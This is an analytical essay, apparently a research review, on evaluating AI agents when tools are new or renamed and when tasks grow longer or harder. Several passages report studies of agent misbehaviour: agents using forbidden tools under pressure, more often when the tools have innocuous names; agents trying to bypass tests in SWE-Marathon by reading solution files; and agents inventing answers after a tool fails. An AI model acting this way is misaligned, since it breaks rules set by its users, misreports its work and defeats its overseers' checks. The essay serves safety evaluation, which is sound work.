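Liu and colleagues conclude that training restores performance on a schema only when that schema is in the training data, but in their own experiments, practice with one unfamiliar protocol sometimes helped with another. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on transactions alone, its success with fully merged tools rose from 37% to 75%, although it had not practised on merged tools. In one reinforcement learning run on transactions, success with schema discovery rose from 7% to 49%. These gains disappeared on average in the test of new operators, so developers can't rely on them. All of this evidence comes from one model with four billion parameters, and larger models may transfer more.

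### New for the task and new for the model

These results require distinguishing tools that are new for the task from tools that are new for the model. A tool is new for the task if it changes what the agent can do or what happens when it acts, and new for the model if its wording or calling convention was absent from training. "manage_files" is new for the assistant's model but not for its task, because the assistant can still move and delete the same files.

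A tool can also be new to the job but familiar to the model. Suppose IT gives the office assistant a command line, which is new to the job because one command can remove a whole folder. The command for deleting files, "rm", was very likely common in the underlying model's earlier training, so the model may use it more fluently than "manage_files".

Schemas also vary in how new they are to the model. "remove_file" is a synonym that probably occurred in its earlier training, "fn_1748c5" is a meaningless string, and a transaction requires a different procedure. The study suggests that differences in procedure affect task completion much more than differences in wording. A developer describing the training range should therefore list the calling conventions used in training as well as the tool names.

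### Renamed planning problems

Researchers used renaming to test language models well before the current interest in tool schemas. In Blocksworld, a standard planning problem, the model must stack blocks in a given arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld replaces the names of the actions and of the facts about the blocks with words that give no clue to their meaning. Every plan for one version translates into a plan for the other, so the two pass the translation test.

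In 2024, the results looked like strong evidence that models relied on familiar words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reports that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.5% of the Blocksworld problems but did very poorly on the disguised "Mystery" version, and attributes this to "approximate retrieval" rather than planning. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview did better, solving 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of a randomised version.

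Later models lose much less performance when names are changed. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 harder tasks in eight planning domains and tested models on them with the ordinary names and with random strings in place of all the names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks with the ordinary names and 231 with the random ones. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93 and GPT-4.1 from 20 to zero.

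Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so training on similar problems may have helped. It never recognised the other four, but lost only seven tasks across them. Corrêa and colleagues found that it used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, so even when a stronger model gets the same answer under unfamiliar names, it may need more reasoning to do so.

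Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with anywhere from none to all of the names replaced. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40%. The exact size of the drop is uncertain with only 40 problems, but harder problems can't be the cause, because the shortest solution to each problem stayed the same length.

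This drop is much larger than the few points that most models lost in Liu and colleagues' renaming test. A likely reason is that the planning problems had no descriptions. The renaming also disguised the facts about the blocks, whereas a tool called "fn_1748c5" kept a plain English description. If this explanation is right, a company can rename tools fairly safely only while the schema still explains what they do.

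### Tool names and rule-breaking

Names seem to matter more when an agent has to decide whether it should use a tool at all. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents two tools that could complete the same job, one safe and one harmful. The system prompt identified the harmful tool by name, described the damage it would cause and warned the agent not to use it. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages about matters such as deadlines or money. The researchers recorded the share of scenarios in which the agent eventually used the harmful tool.

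They then gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and left its function and the warning unchanged. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode". Across 12 models, the average share of scenarios with a violation rose from 46.9% to 64.2%:

| Model | Revealing name | Innocuous name |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
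| o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.8% | 78.6% |

The three models that looked safest when the tools had revealing names had the largest increases in rule-breaking. The models that already broke the rule in three quarters of scenarios had less room to get worse, so a small increase doesn't show that a model was more sensitive to the warning. When asked directly, the models almost always answered that the harmful tool was off limits. Sehwag and colleagues call this pattern "shallow alignment" because the models' restraint depended more on alarming words than on the stated consequences.

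These experiments put the agents under unusual pressure. The agents committed violations earlier when the tools had innocuous names, after an average of 1.5 urgent messages instead of 2.5, and some violations came before the first message. But the safe tool failed from the start and only the harmful one could finish the job, so the results don't show how much an innocuous name would matter in ordinary work, where safe tools usually succeed. The models are also at least a year old, and newer ones may rely less on names.

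*Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026) offers some evidence from a different setting, the ASB benchmark, in which attackers try to get an agent to use a harmful tool. Many of the attackers' tools have names that suggest a threat. Replacing these names with neutral ones raised the attackers' success rate from 36.7% to 48.3% against GPT-5-mini and from 20.9% to 34.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing only the formatting of the names or only the descriptions had no clear effect on either model.

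A neutral name may also suggest a different function. Only ten of the 30 tools that could be renamed passed a blind check of whether the new name still described the same function. Some of the extra successes might therefore come from agents misunderstanding the tool rather than overlooking a danger. The translation test can't detect this, because the decoder returns the same action however a reader would interpret the name. To find out whether an agent ignores danger, an evaluator also needs to ask people who haven't seen the old name what they think the tool does.

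The safety results differ from Liu and colleagues' finding that names hardly matter, probably because the tasks are different. A model choosing the tool that sets a thermostat can use the description if the name is uninformative. But if an alarming name helps deter a model from using a tool, an accurate description may not have the same effect. An agent could therefore complete as many tasks after a renaming but break more rules. If IT renamed "delete_file" to "free_up_space", the company would have to count unauthorised deletions again, even if the assistant's other work was as good as before.

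### Shift or robustness check

A reworded schema arguably isn't a distribution shift, because the files, the available actions and the user's wishes stay the same. If every new label counted as a shift, so would every minor software update, and a developer could rename old tools and claim that an agent generalises to new ones. Liu and colleagues list robustness to equivalent schemas separately from robustness to distribution shift. They recommend that evaluations report results over a small set of equivalent schemas.

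However, the schema is part of the model's input, and changing it can make a successful agent fail every task. Training on the original schema often doesn't prevent this. Even if the new tool is equivalent to the old one, an agent that misuses it can still lose a user's file. In the older vocabulary, a reworded schema is a covariate shift, because the correct action is the same once translated between schemas.

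The second argument is stronger for safety claims, because a promise about an agent's behaviour has to cover the interfaces it will actually use. But a reworded schema should count as a shift in the interface only, so a good result under it supports only a claim about interface changes. Suppose the five additional tools in the company's announcement were renamed versions of the original 12. If the assistant never deleted a file without permission, the company would have evidence that the deletion rule doesn't depend on the original names, but no evidence about how the assistant would behave with a tool that can do something the original 12 could not.

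## Tools that are new in function or consequence

If a tool does something the original 12 could not, it fails the translation test, because no sequence of old calls leads to the same end state. The failure alone doesn't show how the tool differs, or whether the difference matters for the deletion rule. For that, it helps to write a tool $u$ as a function. A call takes the current state of the world $s$ and the arguments $x$, and produces an observation $o$ and a new state $s'$:

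$$f_u(s, x) = (o, s') \quad \text{for } (s, x) \in P_u$$

The tool's preconditions are the set $P_u$ of states and arguments for which the call works. For "delete_file", $s$ is the contents of the drive, $x$ is a path, $o$ is a confirmation and $s'$ is the drive without the file. The call works only if the file exists and the assistant's account has permission to delete it. Both $f_u$ and $P_u$ can change while the schema stays the same.

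### What can change behind the schema

A tool's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. Suppose the drive's search tool used to return every match and now returns only the first 50. The assistant might miss other copies of a file and ask permission to delete what it believes is the last one. An evaluator can test for such changes by running the old and new versions with the same arguments from the same starting state, then comparing the observations and end states. For the search tool, some starting states need to contain more than 50 matches, because otherwise both versions return the same results.

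A tool's preconditions, or the order in which tools must run, can also change. For example, the drive might start requiring the assistant to check out a file before moving it. Testers can check for this by replaying sequences of calls that used to work and sequences that used to fail, and seeing whether any results differ. The sequences that used to fail are easy to forget, but they are needed to catch loosened preconditions. If "delete_file" used to fail when a colleague had the file open and no longer does, every sequence that used to work still works. The assistant can learn about a stricter precondition from the error message it produces, but it gets no signal when a looser one removes a safeguard.

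Some new tools have an effect that no earlier tool had. For example, a tool that creates a public link to a file leaves the file in place but lets strangers read it. To check for such an effect, the evaluator should record the state before and after the call, list every difference, and check whether any sequence of calls to the older tools could have produced the same changes. The record has to cover more than the file named in the call, or it will omit the change in who can read the file.

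Finally, a tool can make a familiar kind of change with more authority or less chance of reversal. If IT connects "delete_file" to an administrator's account, the code stays the same, but $P_u$ now includes colleagues' private files. The evaluator can detect this in a sandbox by trying the tool on objects that the old account could not change. To test reversibility, the evaluator can try to get from $s'$ back to $s$ before anyone would need what was lost, using only the tools that the assistant and its users have.

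Irreversibility matters especially because some training methods teach agents to learn about new tools by trying them. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, train models to make exploratory calls before starting the task. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolCompass*, try to direct such exploration towards relevant tools. In one of their examples, an agent that has to buy earbuds calls the ordering tool with the made-up card number 1 and address number 1. The simulated shop rejects the call, and the agent looks up the right numbers. The researchers count this as useful exploration, and it does help complete the task. But the call would have placed an order if the account had contained a card and an address with those numbers. An agent that tried out an unfamiliar deletion tool this way could break the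 deletion rule with its first call.

### The OpenAgent experiments

Lv and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on tools with changed functions. Their problem setting, OpenAgent, covers shifts in queries, tools, observations and whole domains. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained one agent to imitate correct runs and another by reinforcement learning.

Like the office assistant, the agents had 12 tools. These queried a database of places in Beijing, in which random strings replaced the real names and phone numbers so that the model could not answer from memory. One tool took a place's name and returned its coordinates, another took the coordinates and returned the phone number, and a third took the phone number and returned the name. To get from a name to a phone number, an agent therefore had to look up the coordinates first. Other tools returned districts, categories,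 distances and discounted ticket prices. Tasks took one to six tool calls.

The table shows the share of test tasks each agent solved at the end of training. A range covers the results from several runs of the test, each with a different tool changed or added.

| Test | Untrained model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29% | 82% | 91% |
| Meaningless name, same function | 22–23% | 60–68% | 79–91% |
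| Familiar name, different function | 19–23% | 41–57% | 64–74% |
| Changed discount rule | 28–30% | 69–76% | 92–93% |
| Composite tool added | 23–36% | 80–82% | 88–93% |
| Reversed order of lookups | 20% | 40% | 44% |
| Medical domain | 27% | 59% | 88% |

These figures cover all 880 tasks, including many that don't need the changed tool, so the drops on the affected tasks alone were larger.

In the misleading-name test, the familiar tool "search_map_coordinates" was still available, but according to its new description, it returned only the fixed coordinates of the Eiffel Tower. A new tool, "lookup_location_latlong", took over its original function. For each of the three tools tested this way, both agents lost more accuracy than when the tool kept its function but got a meaningless name. The new tool's unfamiliar name explains little of this loss, because when the researchers only replaced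 a tool's name with a synonym, the imitation agent lost at most seven points and the reinforcement-learning agent at most four. The agents evidently kept calling the old tool because of its name, even though its description showed that it no longer did what they needed.

The changed-rule test altered a number in the tool's description. A tool that had returned half the adult ticket price now returned a tenth of it, and the agent had to work out the original price. Reinforcement learning produced an agent that handled this without any loss. The imitation agent sometimes read the new rule and failed to apply it. In one run it wrote that the discount factor was 0.1, then gave 18.8 divided by 0.1 as 94. That is the answer for a factor of 0.2, which the child ticket tool had used in training. (It put the correct figure, 188, in brackets.)

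When the researchers added a tool that combined two familiar lookups, the imitation agent still solved about as many tasks as before, but it used the new tool for only about 1% of its calls. The reinforcement-learning agent used the composite tools for 4% to 15% of its calls. An agent can therefore score well with a new tool available while ignoring it, so a high score alone doesn't show that the agent can use the tool. The company's announcement about five additional tools has the same weakness unless it reports how often the assistant called them.

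Reversing the order of the lookups caused the largest losses. Both trained agents often followed the order from training, although the documentation stated the new one. The untrained model kept 69% of its ordinary accuracy, while each trained agent kept only 48%. This suggests that training on one fixed set of tools made the agents more accurate but also made them habitually follow the order they had learned. However, the test also changed tool names, which may explain part of the loss. For example, it replaced the tool that found a name for a phone number with a differently named tool that found a phone number for a name. The size of the imitation agent's loss is also uncertain, because the paper's main results table lists a much smaller loss than its appendix.

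In the medical test, every tool had an exact counterpart. For instance, the price of a child's ticket became the price of a vaccine. The test changed the subject and the names but kept the structure of the lookups, so it was mainly a change of interface. The reinforcement-learning agent lost only about four points.

The reinforcement-learning agent's advantage depended on the shift. When the researchers surrounded the user's request with polite but irrelevant text, its score fell from 91% to 61%, while the imitation agent's fell from 82% to 75%. When a tool returned an error that named a replacement, the reinforcement-learning agent usually switched and solved about 89% of tasks, compared with 49% to 65% for the imitation agent. Both did badly when the tool returned nothing.

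Neither agent was good at stopping when an essential tool had failed and had no alternative. The imitation agent refused to answer in only 0.2% of these cases. The other agent often noted the failure and invented an answer anyway, in one run by assuming a distance of 10,000 metres. Lv and colleagues then altered 30% of the imitation data by adding renamed tools, unexpected feedback and unsolvable tasks. The imitation agent's refusal rate rose to 99.6%, and misleading tool names reduced its accuracy by 4% instead of about half. But the altered data included cases where a tool failed and refusal was the correct response, so the situation was no longer new to the agent.

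The researchers repeated many of the tests with a real map service instead of the simulated distance tool and found the same patterns. But they tested only one small model from 2024 on a narrow set of tasks, and larger models may read tool descriptions more carefully. A more important limitation for the company is that none of the 12 tools could change the database. The study provides evidence about changes in behaviour and preconditions, but none about new effects, new authority or irreversible actions. It also gave the agents no safety rules to follow.

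### Hard cases for the assistant

Suppose IT adds "sync_folder", described as a tool that makes a backup folder match its source. It copies new files across and silently deletes any backup file that has no match. The old copying and deletion tools could produce the same result, but the effect of a single call now depends on the contents of folders the assistant may not have looked at. The same call might delete nothing on Monday and 300 files on Friday. In training, a file disappeared only when the assistant named it in a call to "delete_file". An assistant that had learned only to ask before calling that tool would run the sync without asking.

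An archive that erases files after 90 days is harder to classify. Until then, anyone can restore the file, so an evaluator who compares the drive before and after the run will see a harmless move. The test therefore has to advance the clock by at least 90 days. Whether the assistant has broken the rule depends on whether someone with authority over the file knows about the deadline. The company could reasonably treat archiving as deletion unless the user has accepted the expiry date.

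A composite tool can remove choices that an assistant had when the steps were separate. Suppose "process_invoice" finds an invoice, moves it to the supplier's folder and deletes the original scan, which used to take three calls. If the old tools remain available, the composite only adds a shortcut. If IT removes them, the assistant can no longer move an invoice without deleting the scan. It also has to decide on the deletion before it sees what the search finds. The resulting files may be identical to those from the three old calls, but the assistant can no longer look at the scan and ask before deleting it.

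Developers should judge whether an agent's use of a command line, or shell, is new by what each command does. The shell's schema has one argument, a command, which can list a folder, erase it or install another program. If the training logs contain 5,000 shell calls that only list and read files, a command that deletes files is still new in function. Fang and colleagues take a similar approach in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that an agent operates by writing Python code. They label each app function called in the code, rather than treating the code environment as a single tool.

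The last case is a well-known accounting program. The model has very likely read its manuals and can explain that voiding a payment is permanent, but it has never operated the program. Reading the manuals may help the model choose the right command, but it is weaker evidence that the model will stop and ask in the middle of a job, since the models in PropensityBench often used a tool they knew was off limits.

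### New to which training

The accounting program is new to the assistant's tool training, but the underlying model was trained on text that mentions it. A tool can also be new only to safety training. Suppose the company taught the deletion rule using only examples of "delete_file". The assistant's "move_file" tool replaces any file of the same name at the destination, so it can also destroy a file. The assistant may have called it thousands of times without ever being taught that replacing a file counts as deleting it.

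| Tool or action | In earlier text? | In tool-use training? | In safety training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "delete_file" | Very likely, as similar commands | Yes | Yes |
| "move_file", replacing an existing file | Very likely | Yes | No |
| Voiding a payment in the accounting program | Very likely | No | No |
| An in-house tool that cancels legal holds on files | Probably not | No | No |

A model whose earlier training text covered almost every kind of software may rarely meet anything entirely new, but later training on a few tools can apparently override that broader knowledge. The earlier text still matters. Fang and colleagues suggest that some commercial models did well on familiar AppWorld tasks because their training data already covered related apps. But both trained agents lost more than half of their accuracy on OpenAgent's reversed lookups, which would hardly have been strange to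 a model trained on such broad text.

A claim that a tool is new should name the stage of training it is new relative to. If the claim is that the assistant can operate the tool, the relevant comparison is with tool-use training. If the claim is that the assistant will follow the deletion rule, the relevant comparison is with the examples that taught the rule, which may involve far fewer tools. It is hardest to establish that a tool is new relative to the text from earlier training, but the assistant is unlikely to have seen a tool that was invented for the test and has an unusual effect.

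### Ways of holding tools out

Researchers usually test an agent on unseen tools by training it on part of a collection of tools and testing it on the rest. The simplest split is by name, which keeps the exact test tools out of training but may leave near-duplicates in. For example, Gmail's deletion tool counts as unseen if training included only Outlook's, even though both delete a message.

Splitting by provider or category removes some of these duplicates. ToolBench, a collection of tasks that Qin and colleagues built on more than 16,000 real web services, helped to establish this approach. Its tests distinguish new requests for familiar tools, unseen tools from familiar categories, and tools from unseen categories. Gao and colleagues report results on a later, more stable version. On tasks with a single tool, their training raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

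| Tools in the test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 49% | 66% |
| Unseen, familiar category | 51% | 66% |
| Unseen category | 44% | 65% |

The model gained the most on the categories that were supposed to be furthest from training. It may have learned a general skill, but the split may also contain few tools with new functions. A weather service and a sports database belong to different categories, yet both take a query and return information. The labels are also based on ToolBench's full training set, while this model trained on only 2,300 of its requests, so some of the "familiar" tools may have been new to it.

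Fang and colleagues go further in separating a tool's subject from its function. In AppWorld, they test agents on tasks that require Amazon or Gmail, apps that no training task required. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3.5-4B succeeded on 58% of tasks with familiar apps and 57% of tasks with unseen ones. The functions again overlap, since searching for a product on Amazon resembles searching for a song on Spotify. Their method, ToolCompass, uses this overlap by training the model to represent calls with the same function similarly across apps. With it, success rose to 71% on familiar apps and 65% on unseen ones.

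The researchers also ran a smaller experiment in which whole classes of function were missing from training. They sorted the 4,545 tools in a second benchmark, FTRL, into nine classes. They removed all tools for calculating, analysing and identifying things, then tested the model on tasks that needed at least one of them. ToolCompass scored 60.4 and ordinary reinforcement learning 56.7, on a measure that combines the share of subtasks solved with how few calls were wasted. The experiment doesn't show how much removing the classes lowered these scores, because it doesn't include a model that trained on them. All nine classes concern finding, checking or transforming information, and none involves deleting, sending or paying, so even this strict split can't show how an agent treats unfamiliar consequences.

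AppWorld's 14 classes include deletion, sending messages and moving money, but each tool gets only one label, for its main function. "sync_folder" would probably be labelled as copying and the expiring archive as organising, so an evaluator could hold out the deletion class and still leave both tools in training. The deletion class also covers cancelling, so it can group cancelling a reservation that is easy to rebook with deleting a file that nobody can recover.

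The remaining option, untested in these studies, is to hold out an effect. The developer would remove from training every call that causes the effect, by any tool, and then test the agent on tools that cause it. This would catch the sync, the archive and the relevant shell commands. It requires a sandbox that records side effects and delayed changes, and it can't remove what the model has read. The developer also couldn't directly teach a rule about an effect that was entirely absent from training. For its deletion rule, the company could train with "delete_file" and hold out replacement, syncing and expiry, which destroy files by other routes. To test whether the assistant had learned a broader principle, such as asking before any permanent change, it could hold out payments altogether.

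### A criterion for a genuinely new tool

A tool is new relative to a named stage of training if at least one call in the test has an effect, precondition or consequence that no call in that stage had, and the difference changes what the agent should do. A copying tool that works twice as fast doesn't qualify. "sync_folder" doesn't qualify either if every pair of folders in the test already matches, because nothing is at risk and the agent has no reason to ask first.

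Whether a tool counts as new depends on how finely the evaluator describes its effects. Nearly every tool is new if deleting a PDF and deleting a spreadsheet count as different effects, and almost none is if both count as "changes to the drive". The evaluator can use the rule being tested to decide which differences matter. For the deletion rule, the file format doesn't matter, but it does matter whether a file becomes unrecoverable, when that happens, whose file it is, and whether the assistant named it. The evaluator should list these differences before the test so that a developer can't choose the level of detail that makes the result look most impressive.

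The agent also needs a way to discover the difference, either from the tool's description or from a safe check. If the sync tool's documentation doesn't mention deletions and the tool has no preview, an unauthorised deletion shows that the tool is dangerous, but it is weak evidence about whether the assistant would respect the rule when it understood the consequences.

By this standard, the sync tool might be the only one of the company's five additional tools that is new to safety training. The evidence for the claim would then come from the times the assistant considered running a sync that would have removed files. If this happened three times and the assistant asked each time, the company has three relevant observations, even if the assistant made hundreds of calls to the other four tools.

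## Separating length, difficulty and tool novelty

Suppose the company gives the office assistant a sync tool and longer jobs in the same month, and the assistant's rate of unauthorised deletions per opportunity rises. Because this is a rate per opportunity, the extra chances to delete something in a longer job can't explain the rise. But the longer jobs may also involve harder decisions, so the company still can't tell whether length, difficulty or the new tool is responsible. These three properties usually change together in ordinary work, so separating them takes an experiment designed to do so.

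### Why the three change together

Long tasks often differ from short ones in more than length. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assembles 20 projects that would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, chosen because they are hard to split into small independent tasks. They include building a copy of the chat program Slack and rewriting Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many servers, in a different programming language. The paper tests 13 combinations of model and scaffold, and none succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. An agent that does worse on these projects than on one-hour bug fixes might be struggling with design decisions that a bug fix doesn't require, rather than with the length of the run.

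Shortening a hard task doesn't necessarily make it easy. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), agents manage a simulated company for 500 days. In a 50-day version, every model still finished with less cash than it started with. Length was therefore not the only obstacle, although 50 days may also be too short for investments to pay off.

Difficulty can in turn make runs longer, because a confused agent retries. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (Nie, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with table-processing tasks that require exactly 4, 8 or 16 tool calls. At each step the agent reads the tables produced so far and chooses between two possible next calls, one of which is right. A wrong call changes nothing but counts toward a limit of twice the required number of calls. On the 16-call tasks, Qwen3-8B without special training averaged 32 calls, the maximum, when its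 input contained every table in full, and about 20 when its input contained only the tables needed for the next call. The experiment changed the agent's input and not its tools, but an unfamiliar tool that causes rejected calls would lengthen a run in the same way.

Some new tools add steps by design. Suppose a job takes 35 calls, 20 of them deletions. If IT replaces the deletion tool with the transaction version, which needs three calls per deletion, the same job takes 75 calls, almost twice the length of the assistant's longest training run. If the assistant then broke the rule more often, either the unfamiliar protocol or the longer history could be the cause.

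The length of a run also depends on the agent's habits. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents trained with different horizons. On a task in the Vim text editor, one agent averaged 13 rounds and succeeded in five of eight attempts, while an agent with twice the training horizon averaged 23 rounds and succeeded in three. On another task, the second agent often produced a working script, then broke it while trying to fix a minor formatting problem. Eight attempts are too few to establish the difference in success, but the second agent's runs were clearly longer on the same Vim task. Experimenters should therefore set the length a task requires in advance and treat the length of the agent's run as a result.

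### Competence and restraint

An agent's skill can also distort the comparison, because an agent may try to misuse a tool and fail. Suppose the company gives two versions of the assistant 100 opportunities each to run a sync that would delete files without permission. The older version tries ten times but gets the arguments wrong in eight of the calls, so it deletes files twice. The newer version tries five times and succeeds every time. If the company counts only the deletions, the older version appears safer, at 2% against 5%, although it tried to break the rule twice as often.

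SWE-Marathon shows how much the choice of event matters. Desai and colleagues used a language model to check all 1,300 runs for attempts to pass the tests without doing the work, such as reading a solution file. About 13.8% of the runs contained such an attempt, and in 10.2% the agent submitted work that included a clear bypass. The benchmark's defences caught all 132 of these bypasses, so none earned a pass. Counting only successful cheating would have given every model a perfect record, which would have reflected the defences rather than the models' restraint.

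The rates also differed greatly between models. GPT-5.5 handed in a bypass in 26% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. MiniMax M2.7 never did, but the rate alone can't show whether the model was honest or rarely got far enough to build a bypass.

The company can reduce this problem by counting attempted violations, including calls that the scaffold rejects. It can also give the assistant a second version of each task in which the user has already approved the deletion. If the assistant completes 95% of the approved syncs and attempts only 1% of the unapproved ones, a lack of skill doesn't explain its restraint. If it completes only 20% of the approved ones, the low violation rate is much weaker evidence of restraint. The approved version also reveals an assistant that asks about everything, since it will keep asking after the user has agreed.

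Incompetence can also raise the violation rate. An assistant that confuses the source folder with the backup may delete files it was trying to copy. Such accidents would happen in both versions of the task, so comparing them helps distinguish accidents from disregard for the rule.

### Making a task longer

One way to vary length is to build longer versions of the same task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, which defined required length, $H^*$, describes two ways of doing so in a benchmark called HORIZON. Depth extension inserts steps that even an optimal agent can't skip. Breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one job. At extension level $s$, the required lengths are

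$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s), \qquad H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

Here $\Delta(s)$ is the number of inserted actions, which grows with each level of depth, and $\varepsilon(s)$ is the number of extra actions needed to coordinate the joined tasks, such as checking that the second task hasn't undone the first. Each level typically adds one or two permission checks in operating-system tasks and may add two or three filtering operations in database tasks.

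Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, with models including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. As tasks got longer, success generally held steady or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few extensions on web tasks and after more extensions on operating-system and database tasks. Robot tasks became much harder with even small extensions. In the other three domains, the models' scores were close together after the drop, so very long tasks did little to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

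If an agent completes each subtask 90% of the time, its success rate falls from 90% to 81%, 73% and 66% as subtasks are added, so the biggest losses come first. A curve that plateaus and then collapses doesn't fit this pattern, which suggests that compounding failures aren't the only cause. However, a constant failure rate per action could also produce a late collapse if later extension levels add more actions than earlier ones.

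The inserted steps may also be harder than the original ones. Each level includes all the tasks from the level below plus longer ones, and the researchers describe comparisons between neighbouring levels as "controlled by construction". This design keeps the type of task and the scoring the same, but it doesn't control for the difficulty of the inserted steps.

To find out why runs failed, the researchers had a language model sort the failures into seven categories. Its labels closely matched a human annotator's on 40 runs. Planning errors and lost information accounted for a substantial share of the failures. Peng and colleagues point out that one run can have several labels and that the labels are assigned after the fact. The labels describe how agents failed but don't establish the cause.

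Both kinds of extension would need care with the deletion rule. If the company lengthened a job by inserting permission checks, the checks might remind the assistant to ask before deleting, and the longer job would look safer for a reason unrelated to length. Joining three filing jobs preserves the original steps, which makes it easier to keep their difficulty constant. But the assistant then has to switch between goals, and its history fills with material from the other jobs. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason for longer, joins short problems into chains in which later problems depend on earlier ones. This raises dependency depth along with length, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

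### Training at different lengths

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compares training tasks that have the same decision rules and reasoning structure and differ only in how many actions they require. Increasing task length alone made reinforcement learning severely unstable. The researchers attribute this to exploration, since an agent that has to get more actions right reaches the goal less often, and to credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to the final reward.

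Shortening the training tasks made learning more stable, and the resulting models did better on longer versions that they weren't trained on. A lay summary of the study lists the tasks as Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. It describes shortening them by letting the agent use higher-level actions that bundle several steps, and by dividing the goal into subgoals.

This is some of the most direct evidence that training on short tasks can carry over to longer ones, but the study may not fully separate length from difficulty and tool novelty. According to labindex's *horizon length*, an online summary of the study, the researchers varied the length of the Sudoku tasks by changing the number of empty cells. A grid with more empty cells also has fewer clues, so the first few cells may be harder to fill in even though the rules are the same. Bundled actions change the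 agent's tools as well as the length of the task.

Nie and colleagues got a less encouraging result with supervised training. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 4-call workflows, with every table shown in full. The model then completed all 20 test tasks that required 4 calls, five of the 20 that required 8, and none of the 20 that required 16. A copy trained on 16-call workflows completed 17 of the 20 longest tasks, so the model could learn tasks of that length.

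The model trained on short workflows performed poorly on longer ones, but much of this apparent effect of length came from the display, which accumulates tables as a workflow proceeds. When the researchers displayed only the tables needed for the next call, the same model completed 18 of the 20 16-call tasks, even though the number of required calls hadn't changed.

The shorter display also helped by showing the model which tables mattered. To check this, the researchers added a hint that named the necessary tables. With the hint, the model completed seven of 20 tasks with the full display and 19 of 20 with the shorter one, so knowing which tables mattered explained only part of the gap. The amount of text didn't fully explain it either. In a separate test on 8-call tasks, adding eight irrelevant tables increased the average input from 542 to 2,390 tokens, but completed tasks only fell from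 eight to seven out of 20. The remaining gap could come from which tables are visible, where they appear or how much they stand out.

### Matching the difficulty of stages

Difficulty depends on the agent as well as the task. A code change may be easy if a failing test points to the fault and hard if the agent gets no feedback until the end. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend building both the short and long tasks from stages that the agent passes about equally often when it starts each one from a clean checkpoint. The company could, for example, use only filing and deletion decisions that the assistant gets right about 95% of the time when each is tested separately.

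Such a match applies to one agent under one set of conditions, and upgrading the model may undo it. Small samples also make the match easy to get wrong. If the company tries each stage ten times and keeps those that succeeded nine times, some will have passed by luck. If most of the available stages with the new tool are really harder, luck will account for more of the stages kept from that group. The company can correct for this by measuring the chosen stages again in fresh runs before using them.

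Equal success at individual stages doesn't guarantee equal success at whole tasks, even when length has no effect. Nie and colleagues also trained a larger model on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments. After training on tasks of mixed lengths, the model chose the same action as a reference solution 82% of the time, compared with 70% after training on short tasks alone. But it completed only 27 of 90 attempts after mixed-length training, compared with 46 after short-task training. An agent can depart from the reference solution and still succeed, or match it at most steps and fail to recover from one mistake.

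For a safety test, the stages should also match in how much reason they give the agent to break the rule. An assistant may be equally competent at deleting an obvious duplicate and at deleting the only copy of a contract, but more inclined to delete the duplicate without asking. If the long jobs contain more duplicates, their higher violation rate could come from the duplicates rather than from their length. The company could measure the violation rate at each stage from a clean start and match on that too.

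### Resetting or replacing the history

The compaction figures from SWE-Marathon show how easily an effect of history can be confused with other causes. None of the 71 runs with summarised histories passed, whereas about six would have passed at the 8.9% rate of the other runs. If the runs were independent, the chance of no passes at that rate would be about 1 in 750. They weren't fully independent, since agents attempted each project several times, but luck is an unlikely explanation.

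Even so, the summaries may have been only a sign that a run was already failing, rather than a cause of the failure. The choice of model could matter too. The models run with Terminus 2, the scaffold that wrote the summaries, had context windows ranging from 197,000 to one million tokens. A model with a smaller window would need summaries sooner and might also be worse at programming.

To control for differences between projects, Desai and colleagues ranked each project's runs by the number of tokens they used. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%. But each project's runs still came from different models and scaffolds. GPT-5.5, for example, used a median of 0.4 million tokens under one scaffold and 4.8 million under another.

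A controlled version of the comparison would copy a run just before the scaffold summarises its history, then continue one copy with the summary and the other with the full text. Both copies would have the same model, project and past mistakes. TRACE, a study by Min and colleagues that Nie and colleagues cite, evaluates summaries through paired continuations of this kind. Researchers would have to copy the run while there is still room in the context window, so the method can't test what happens once the full history no longer fits.

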